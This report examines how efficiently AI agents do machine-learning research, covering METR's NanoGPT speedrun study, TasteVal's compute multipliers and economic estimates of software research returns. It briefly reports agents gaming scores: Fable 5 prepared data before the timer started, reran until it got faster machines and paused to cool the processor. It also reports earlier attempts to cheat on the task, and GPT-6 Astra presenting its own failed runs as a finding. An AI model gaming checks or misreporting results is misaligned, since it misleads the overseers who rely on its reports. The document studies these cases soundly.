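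Until about January 2025, each 1% speed-up cost around $200, because contestants were mostly using research that others had already paid for. Since then, each has taken about 16 hours of work, a labour cost that METR rounds to $2,500. This is consistent with the total, since the last $200,000 of labour cut the training time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive 1% cuts at about $2,400 each.

The cost of each 1% improvement barely changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR found this surprising, since standard models of research effort predict that improvements get more expensive as the easy ones run out. Both contestants said their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. METR doubts the cost would stay stable over a wider range.

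The evidence for stability is weak. The model's estimates had almost no correlation with the size of a speed-up or its place in the sequence, and they matched the contestants' estimates poorly. For one record, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contestant reported 40. METR notes that the estimates vary between records, but random estimates would also make the hours needed for a given speed-up look constant, as long as the average speed-up per record stayed the same.

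The cost estimate is probably too low. It leaves out people who tried but never set a record, and the researchers whose papers inspired some of the ideas. One contestant reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about the contest, although METR's main text describes this as several days. Spread over his 18 records, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours in the interviews. Processors add much less to the cost, because each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them in total.

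### The expenditure horizon

METR uses the human cost to judge how good an agent is at improving a program. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. If s_A(x) is the agent's speed-up after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human one, the horizon is the largest x for which METR finds s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). In this invented example, people need $2,500 for each 1%:

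| Spent on the agent | Agent's speed-up | Human cost of the same speed-up | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.5% | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | $2,250 | $1,250 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | $3,750 | −$6,250 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but a laboratory should stop spending on the agent long before that. Raising spending on the agent from $500 to $1,000 adds 0.1 percentage points, while spending that extra $500 on a person would add 0.2. The best plan is to spend $500 on the agent and the rest on people.

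The horizon exists only if agents lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. METR notes that the curves crossed this way on two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench. If an agent beat people at every budget, the curves would not cross, and researchers would have to compare the cost of each 1% directly.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR started six models from record 78, which was set in March 2026 and trains in about 86 seconds. Each model could work for up to five days and spend up to $10,000 on inference and experimental compute combined, with 32 H100s for its experiments. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR put the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents could not edit.

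Training runs vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will keep some that only appeared to help. To check for this, METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. In these reruns, the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting program, which gives both models a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added a roughly constant amount of speed-up, even as spending reached thousands of dollars.

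Some of the agents' ideas were good. Opus 4.8 gave more of the training schedule to the final stage, in which the model reads longer passages, and reached the target about 60 steps sooner. GPT-5.5 measured how long each step took and rewrote the code that loads the data. But it also produced about 650 variants of its program, most of them new combinations of the same few settings.

The contest's maintainer said he would accept about 70% of the two models' ideas. He would reject changes that depended too closely on the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of that target. The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour.

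The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of that labour. METR recalculated them at $1,000 and $10,000 for each 1%. Because the agent and the person are level at the horizon, dividing each horizon by the human cost also gives the agent's speed-up at that point:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
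| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

When the human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. The last horizon value exceeds the run's budget, so calculating it presumably meant assuming no further improvement after the run ended. The two models also switch rank at the lowest cost, though the difference there is tiny.

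Experimental compute made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of that compute. Cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizon, which makes it a poor guide to how much money an agent saves. If Opus 4.8 had made the same progress for a tenth of the money, its horizon would have risen only to about $3,600, because its speed-up had almost stopped growing. But the first 1.3% of speed-up would have cost $330 instead of $3,300, about $3,000 less than human labour.

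### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty had predicted this pattern in their apple-picking model. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower part of the tree. In the earlier version of their formula, only the agent was searching. With x dollars spent on the agent and y on people, the share of possible improvements still unfound is

λe^(−kx − hy) + (1 − λ)e^(−hy).

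As before, λ is the share within the agent's reach and k is the rate at which it finds improvements, while h is the rate for people. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second those that only people can find. As long as the agent is the better buy at the start, it remains so until spending on it reaches

x = (1/k) × ln[λ(k − h) / ((1 − λ)h)].

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. Then kx = ln(0.3 × 9 / 0.7), or about 1.35, and the agent should stop after finding 74% of what it can reach. A second run of the same length would find 74% of the remaining 26%, or about a quarter as much as the first. But people find the same proportion of all the improvements that remain per dollar, before and after the agent's run.

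METR's results fit this prediction. GPT-5.5 gained almost 0.8 percentage points between $160 and $2,300, but only 0.02 between $2,300 and $9,400. Opus 4.8's gains slowed sharply after about $3,300. But each curve comes from a single run, so a lucky discovery near the end could have changed its shape.

The model also predicts that an agent will find less in a program that other agents have already improved, while earlier human work should not affect its performance relative to people. Record 78 already contained some improvements made by agents, which may have lowered the scores. METR tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, but the AI models appeared to be using later records from their training data. One wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". This problem affects any test that starts from an old record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) avoids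 it by giving agents the code of a past record, with or without hints, and asking them to reproduce the next improvement.

The model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. An experiment from May 2026 suggests that this matters a great deal. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 competed for two weeks on the contest's optimizer track. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer, the schedule and related settings, and are scored by the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours.

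Opus 4.7 reached 3,100 steps in its first session, 3,040 in a continuation and 2,930 in another, which beat the human record of 2,990. The later sessions did not show the steep decline in gains that the apple-picking model predicts for repeated runs. But the agents built on new optimizers that people were posting online throughout. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

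### Karpathy's autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch project, about one in 35 of the agent's changes helped. Together, the successful changes cut training time by 11%, or about 0.6% each.

Karpathy had not found these changes himself, and he confirmed that their benefits added up. Most were small edits, such as adjusting constants in the optimizer, and some only changed the random seed, which is unlikely to help in other programs. He described the agents as "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

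An 11% cut is equivalent to about 12 successive cuts of 1%. The human labour for it would have cost about $29,000 at the speedrun's recent rate of $2,500 for each 1%, but only $2,300 at the early rate of $200. The lower figure may be closer because Karpathy's program, unlike the speedrun, had not been through nearly two years of public competition. An agent's results can look much more impressive on a program that still has many easy improvements left.

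These totals don't show whether the gains slowed during the search, but the methods Ferreira and colleagues tested on the same task had mostly stopped improving after about 300 trials.

### Newer models

The models in METR's study are no longer the strongest. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs on the optimizer track with 18 models, including several newer ones. The agents had no internet access. They started from a baseline that needs 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the latest human record, and each claim had to pass a test on eight training runs. A selection of results comes from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

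| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run | Gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days | 8% |

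The stronger models kept improving after the first day. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in the first 24 hours and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its daily progress fell by nearly 90%, but each doubling of its running time after the first day removed about 90 steps on average. Opus 4.8 removed 110 steps on the first day and 162 over the next two, a much milder slowdown than in METR's study. Muse Spark 1.1 stalled, removing only eight more steps after the first day.

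The starting points probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. METR's agents started from a recent record, while Prime Intellect's had 690 steps of known human progress to recover. Some models got further than others, but none invented a fundamentally new method or reached the human record. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology, in which agents working for 2.7 days without internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

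Chance also affects the ranking. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the longer curves come from selected runs. Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5, though both led the other models when Prime Intellect compared the models on equal budgets.

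Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the best ones were better at testing them. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping and went back to ideas that had failed in earlier versions of the program. One late recheck saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. Which improvements an agent could reach here seems to have depended largely on how carefully it ran its experiments, whereas the apple-picking model treats each improvement as either within an agent's reach or not.

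A newer model has also beaten a record that older ones could not. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a similar contest to train a network to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 94% accuracy. The record was 1.98 seconds on one processor. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), and neither could beat the record. On the same budget, Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6% by training first on shrunken images, a technique common in contests with larger photographs. Opus 4.8 had listed the idea but wrongly treated it as already part of an existing program, and never tried it.

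The automatic scoring had credited Fable 5 with a 22% gain. Much of that came from tricks such as preparing data before the timer started, rerunning the program until it landed on a faster machine, and pausing for a minute to let the processor cool. Fulcrum's researchers had to audit the solution and rerun it 200 times to find the real gain. People will have to check other agents' results in similar ways, which adds labour to the cost of each improvement. METR's $10,000 budgets did not include this labour, as they covered only the models and processors.

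## How newer models change the yield of an experiment

Claude Fable 5 beat the CIFAR-10 record after Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to do so on the same budget. To learn whether newer models generally get more from a fixed budget, researchers have to give many models the same tasks and experimental compute, and preferably have people attempt the tasks too.

In 2024, METR made an early comparison of AI agents and human experts with RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The agents of that time made fast progress at first but gained little from extra hours. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

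RE-Bench can't show how well the agents chose their experiments, because an agent that writes code quickly can make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

### Separating ideas from code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The Researcher describes each experiment in words and interprets the results, while the Coder writes and runs the code. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call the ability to choose experiments "experimental research taste".

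Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and up to 120 hours of real time. Only the hours when the processor was busy counted towards the 40, so a Researcher could think between experiments without using compute. It could see its score on a validation set but not its score on a hidden test set, and the test score decided the result.

The eight tasks are secret so that the answers stay out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error across the languages. The pool includes menus, spam and cookie notices, and it holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how strictly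 to filter each language and how often to repeat the scarce ones. Giving every language an equal share would mean using all the Zulu text more than four times.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with relevant experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This standard is demanding because it compares the average of a model's six runs with the best of about three people.

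### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the experimental compute the expert needs to reach a score, divided by what the model needs. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. In this invented example, 0 is the score of a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the expert's final score:

| Processor-hours used | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
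|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Newer model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Older model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The newer model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours. The expert needed 40, so the newer model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The older model ends at a score of 0.60, which the expert reached after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. When a model is ahead of the expert, the multiplier is the acceleration factor (AF) used for the robot laboratories, with the best expert as the reference.

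A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean of its multipliers across runs and tasks. A model ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would score about 2.2.

The method cannot distinguish between very weak models, because every model that stays below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared old models with GPT-4 and the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results to the expert's scale. The conversion rates vary up to ninefold between tasks, so the figures for older models are rough.

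They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. A selection of the results, with 95% intervals:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
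| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out for all models changes Opus 5.5's multiplier only slightly, to 2.25.

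Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it was only the Researcher, a difference well within chance.

### Faster gains in efficiency than in results

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0); before that, it doubled every 14.0 months (6.6 to 54). In a statistical test, the change falls at the release of GPT-5.2. But the final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the same test shows no significant change in its trend.

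A small rise in the final score can mean a large rise in the multiplier because an expert's progress slows down during a run. In the invented example, a model that finished at 0.90 would have a multiplier of 0.75, because the expert reached 0.90 after 30 hours. The newer model's final score of 1.10 is only 22% higher, but its multiplier is 2, which is 2.7 times as high. The real results are similar, with the final score rising by 13% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 and the multiplier rising by a factor of 2.7.

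From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the score rose only 1.6-fold. As models approached the experts' level, each further improvement in the score would have taken an expert many more hours, so it added more to the multiplier. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from how experts' scores rise with time rather than from a sudden change in the models.

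There may still have been a real acceleration, but the score data are too noisy to establish it. If the score trend had no real break, the chance of seeing an apparent one this large would be 12%, low enough that a real break cannot be dismissed. The 3.0-month doubling time also rests on 11 models released in less than a year, although it hardly changes when Jaffe and Sherburn vary their method. Dropping the two newest models, for instance, still gives about three months.

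The multiplier is the more useful number for a laboratory that is short of processors. With a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would match the best expert's final result after about 17 hours instead of 40, but its result after 40 hours was only 14% better than the expert's. The saving is in time on a single machine that runs experiments one after another. A laboratory that runs thousands at once can't use each result to plan the rest, so its saving could be larger or smaller.

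Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 to 40 hours, so these results do not show the human advantage at long budgets that METR found in 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign that experts would overtake the models with more compute. On the four tasks for which they plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so the expenditure horizon is undefined for those tasks. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the processor, and an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly salary.

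Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found a better solution after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

Newer models are better at predicting results, which may raise the yield because a Researcher doesn't need to run an experiment whose outcome it can predict. But prediction has improved too slowly to explain much of the recent rise in the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. They measured the error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between training runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed half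 of this gap, and at the current rate they would not close 90% of it until about 2030.

Models were still worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The experts also typically changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and so seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

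### More thinking between experiments

A laboratory can also raise the yield of its experiments by spending more on inference compute, so that the model thinks longer about each one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model had to keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with each increase in reasoning effort and rose again in the fourth version.

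The version with forced thinking was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its highest ordinary setting, for 53% more in total cost. This implies an elasticity of

ln 1.38 / ln 1.53 ≈ 0.76,

so a 1% rise in total spending makes the experiments about 0.76% more efficient. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which puts the elasticity anywhere between about −0.35 and 1.8. The data therefore can't rule out that forced thinking does nothing or even harms the search.

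The elasticity with respect to inference spending alone is lower, because the total cost of each run includes about $100 for the H100 processor. The published costs imply totals of roughly $260 for an ordinary Opus 5.0 run and $400 for one with forced thinking. Inference spending therefore rose by about 86%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.5.

At these prices, extra thinking costs more than the compute it saves. It would shorten a 40-hour search to 29 hours, saving about $28 of processor time but adding about $140 of model use. It would break even if each experiment needed five H100s. For experiments that need thousands, it would save far more than it cost, if the efficiency gain were the same at that scale.

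The extra thinking changed how the model worked. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and read more of the literature. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary version.

Switching to Opus 5.5 was cheaper than forcing Opus 5.0 to think. Their results were statistically indistinguishable, but Opus 5.0 with forced thinking cost 42% more. At the recent rate of model progress, a 1.38-fold gain in efficiency takes 1.4 months.

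### Hidden scoring rules and new ideas

Most research has no exact score to guide it. Jaffe and Sherburn reproduced part of this difficulty by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks. They told the Researcher that a score existed but not how the program calculated it.

When the rule was hidden, Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, but their similar relative sizes suggest that hiding the rule cuts a model's efficiency by about half. The experts could see the rule, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

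In almost every run, both models built their own tests to replace the hidden one. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model therefore built better substitutes, although losing the real score hurt both models by a similar proportion.

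Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the models' solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and label 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, as well as all the experts' official submissions:

| Label | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or standard approach | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
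| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one component | 8% |
| Invented | Includes a component that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. As efficiency improved, submissions moved from adjusting settings to combining known methods. Most were tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and composed in runs above 0.5. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 2026 models.

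The experts invented nothing either, so this is weak evidence that people are more original. There were only about two dozen human submissions. If 5% of expert submissions contained an invention, a sample that small would contain none about 30% of the time. Forty hours on one processor may also favour known methods over untested ones. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who did invent new methods, could work for months.

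In TasteVal, the Researcher never chooses the problem, which is an important part of research. The tasks are also designed to have quick, reliable scores, and scoring takes under ten minutes for most solutions.

### Research without an automatic score

METR has tested models on a wider range of work. It usually reports a time horizon, which *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's original tests, horizons doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

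A doubling every four months is close to TasteVal's 3.0, but a longer horizon does not necessarily mean a higher yield per experiment, because a model might complete a longer task by running more experiments. The horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As with TasteVal, the trend is more reliable than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

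WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model a fixed five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, shows no acceleration. The research group Epoch AI compared it with three other measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A steady trend fitted the WeirdML results best, while progress on the other three sped up, apparently when models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, and it published the comparison in April 2026, before most of the rise that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

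METR's November tests also included research tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is presumably set below what METR would find useful.

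Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65% of the required points. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

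*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. Two of the six lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so even the best benchmark scores don't guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

The tests gave somewhat similar results on originality. The models in TasteVal combined published methods without inventing any, and METR's staff found no useful new evaluations. In Epoch's tasks, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. METR and Epoch relied on their own employees' opinions, but TasteVal's labels came from comparing each solution with the literature, so a shared human bias against AI work is unlikely to explain all of the similarity.

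They also agree that models have trouble judging what a result means. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In TasteVal, the same model was about 1.6 times as efficient as the best expert. If a Researcher in TasteVal misreads a result, it wastes some compute, but the next validation score may expose the mistake. Epoch's pilot had no such score, and a person had to notice the error.

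## Estimates of the returns to software research

The tests of agents and experts covered single projects lasting from hours to months. Economists have also estimated the returns to research for whole fields of software by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast research effort grew over years or decades. If AI systems did all the research on their own software, these returns would help determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

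### The Jones equation

Most of these estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. For software, it becomes

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is software efficiency, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If λ = 0.5, they raise it by only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve. If β = 0, the team can keep up the same percentage growth indefinitely. The NanoGPT speedrun would suggest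 β = 0, since the effort needed for each 1% gain has stayed stable.

When A and L both grow at constant rates, the rise in L^λ offsets the fall in A^(−β). Efficiency then grows r times as fast as effort, where r = λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of processors stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Writing L as cA, where c is the fixed amount of compute, gives

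growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. That is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The next table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Efficiency after 12 months |
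|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13 times the start |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46 times |
| 1 | The same | 4,096 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r would eventually have to fall below 1 as the software neared its physical limits. The table also shows that progress can be fast for a while even when r is below the threshold.

This derivation follows Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and, as the paper notes, treats thinking as the only input to research. If experiments also need a lot of compute, the case for acceleration is weaker than it appears from r alone.

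### Moore's law and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results across a range of industries, products and firms, and finds that research productivity was falling sharply in all of them. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this means each researcher's productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

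The value of r is high in chip-making. Chip density doubled about every two years, growing roughly 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by only about 7% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 5. At that value, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last, so 21 doublings multiply the effort by 18. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, report similar values of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, but warn that both may be too high.

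Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0. Whether automated research would accelerate depends on how quickly they get harder compared with how quickly the research force grows.

For the US economy as a whole, r is much lower. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, and Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of r is 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a model with random variation to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found only weak evidence in the data that research effort affected productivity at all. The two series rise together so closely (their correlation is 0.974) that the 66 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately.

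### Five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers measure how much each version improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform.

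In the other four fields they had only an average rate of improvement for the whole period, and they measured effort by counting the authors of relevant papers. SAT solvers find out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The last column divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort:

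| Field | Period | Data on efficiency | r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 255 measurements | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
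| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

(The chess interval is a rough one, based on the standard error of 0.15.)

Epoch AI, where all three authors worked, gives the chess estimate the most weight. It is just below the threshold of 1, but the data can't rule out a higher value. Even if the estimate is right, automated research on chess programs would slow down only gradually. The fitted values of λ and β are 0.39 and 0.48, so each doubling would take 6% longer than the last.

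The chess data also show that a ratio of growth rates can be a misleading estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. The ratio equals r only once growth has settled to a steady rate. With the fitted r, a 23% annual rise in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run.

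This casts doubt on the other four estimates, because we cannot check whether growth had settled from a single average per field. Erdil and colleagues started from very broad assumptions, under which r could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and updated them on that one number. Their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning were very close to the simple ratios. If the ratio for computer vision were as far off as the one for chess, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.4. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but we could not detect it from the data.

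SAT solvers have the only interval entirely above 1, although Epoch AI's summary describes none of the results as statistically significant. The evidence for that estimate is thin, because the two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the threshold. The argument for acceleration depends on software taking less compute to run, so that more AI researchers fit on the same processors. But the computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs.

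### The case for an r above 1

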